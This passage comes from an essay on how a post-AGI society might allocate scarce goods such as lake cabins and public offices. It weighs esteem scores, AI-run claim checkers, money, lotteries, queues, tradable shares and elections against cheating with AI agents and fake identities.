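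Money might not disappear. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that prices would persist as long as many parties trade, because prices carry information, and that even enormous abundance would be finite. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, expect that advanced AI could greatly increase the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and categorize the main proposals for sharing the gains. In that future, esteem would exist alongside large fortunes, and people could try to use each to gain the other.

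### Judging people one knows

People could also ignore scores and rely on what they know about each other. The cooked-meat seller in Rongcheng did not need his official stars because his customers knew him. Friends who share a boat can decide who deserves it next weekend, and false accounts will not influence them. Willemyns adds in *At least you're likable* that people compete for status within separate fields, so a junior academic does not envy a hedge fund manager. Esteem could therefore work well inside a choir, a laboratory or a village.

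Esteem allocates scarce goods badly when strangers want the same thing. In a town of 30,000 where everyone knows 300 others at random, a resident has a 1 percent chance of knowing any particular applicant and a 1 in 10,000 chance of knowing both of two applicants, so about three people in the town can compare them from personal knowledge. In a city of 3 million, the expected number is 0.03. Real acquaintances cluster, so two neighbours will have more acquaintances in common than this, and two people from opposite ends of the city will have fewer.

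The lake could belong to one village, which would choose among people it knew. But outsiders would never get a cabin, and the luck of living near the lake would matter more than anything people did. Judging esteem within separate fields has a similar problem. If a chef and a physicist both wanted the last cabin, there would be no common scale for comparing the admiration of cooks with that of physicists.

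People may also know each other less well if they talk to AI instead. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him but would rather talk to an AI than to some of her other friends. This is only one case, but esteem among acquaintances depends on the time they spend together.

### Using AI to check

If AI can produce a million claims a week, it can also read them. It could look for rings of accounts that praise each other, check a claimed favour against the supposed recipient's calendar, and read an unknown applicant's work in full, which no busy human would do. The last would be a large benefit, because people with no standing rarely get a hearing now.

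Submitting claims in bulk still favours cheats if submissions are free. The hypothetical checker in this table rejects 95 percent of false claims and 2 percent of honest ones.

| Honest claims | False claims | Honest claims accepted | False claims accepted | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 980 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 980 | 5,000 | 84% |

To keep the false share below 10 percent in the second case, the checker would have to catch about 99.9 percent of false claims. That may be achievable for computer code or mathematical proofs, which a machine can test. It is much less likely for a claim that someone comforted a widow, and no test of a poem can show that its author felt anything. Limiting the number of claims per person would help more than a better checker, if each person has only one identity.

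Someone would also have to control the checker, and authority is one of the goods the system is meant to allocate. Whoever trained a society's checker could influence who got the cabins, the offices and the best doctors, much as the editor of Moltbook's checklist could influence votes. The society would need to choose that person without relying on the checker's scores.

### Money is gamed too

Societies that use money survive counterfeiting, theft and laundering. A reputation society could presumably tolerate some cheating too, and critics who demand a perfect score are holding esteem to a stricter standard than people apply to money.

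But money has protections that esteem lacks. People can spend each dollar only once, but they can praise a thousand people without running out of praise. A theft victim has a reason to complain, whereas the applicant pushed into 51st place by Nadia's false admirers will never find out. Someone who outbids everyone for a cabin this year also has less to bid next year, but someone who wins it through esteem keeps that esteem and will probably win again.

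A society could copy some of these protections by giving everyone a fixed number of points a year to award to others, or by deducting points when people use their standing. Limited points make praise more informative but also worth trading, so a person could offer unused points in return for a week at the lake. As the score comes to work more like money, it becomes a worse measure of what people think of each other.

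### Allocating without standing

Other rules would not ask anyone to judge merit. Each gives up something different.

| Rule | What organisers have to check | What cheats could do with AI agents | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | One ticket per person | Enter under many names | Any link to need, talent or effort |
| Queue | Who came first | Have agents hold their places | The time people spend waiting |
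| Equal shares | One claim per person | Claim under many names | Anything nobody can divide |
| Vote | One ballot per person | Vote under many names and persuade real voters | The wishes of those outvoted |

Three of the four need proof of personhood, which rented accounts can undermine. But they need nothing else, and it is much easier to check that Nadia is one person than to check that she is a good person. A lottery also ends the competition for publicity, because effort doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning.

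The lake example shows the drawbacks of lotteries, turns and equal shares. A lottery gives each of the 5,000 applicants a 1 percent chance a year, so a person who enters every year for 40 years has about a one-in-three chance of living there. If they took turns, some would wait up to 100 years. Equal shares would give everyone about three and a half days a year, which is fair and may be pleasant, but is too little time for anyone to keep a garden.

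A queue makes more sense for things that many people want a little, such as a museum visit. It would work worse in a society without jobs, because people with more free time can wait longer, and Hirsch's warning about wasted effort applies to waiting as much as to studying. Online, an agent can join a queue in the first millisecond, so arriving first would not show how much its owner wants a place.

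Equal shares that people can trade avoid some of this waste. In *Note Biografiche*, a set of reflections on Fred Hirsch's ideas, his son Donald considers vouchers for scarce road space in London. Everyone would get the same amount and could sell what they didn't use. He expects poorer people would sell more of theirs because they need other things more, but he doesn't know whether that matters. It would matter less in a society with free basics, since nobody would have to trade days at the lake for food. People could still trade them for other scarce things, and after some years a few enthusiasts might hold most of the summer days.

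Authority is the hardest good to allocate without esteem, because it affects everyone the winner governs. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot but elected its generals, presumably because an incompetent general could lose a war. Elections also depend on esteem, and they are vulnerable to chatbots like those that shifted people's views on candidates in the studies Petrova described. But an election has a fixed date, a limited number of candidates, and opponents with a strong reason to expose lies, whereas Nadia's standing rises a little every day without anyone checking it.

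Organisers can also combine a lottery with a modest test of standing or skill. If 2,000 of the 5,000 applicants meet a basic standard, such as having looked after a shared place before, and the committee draws 50 of their names, each has a 2.5 percent chance. Faking a record good enough to pass is worth a fortieth as much as faking a place at the top of a ranking, and faking anything beyond the standard is worth nothing. The town can no longer reward its best-loved residents with a cabin. It would want a much higher standard for choosing a surgeon or a general, and cheats would concentrate on that test.
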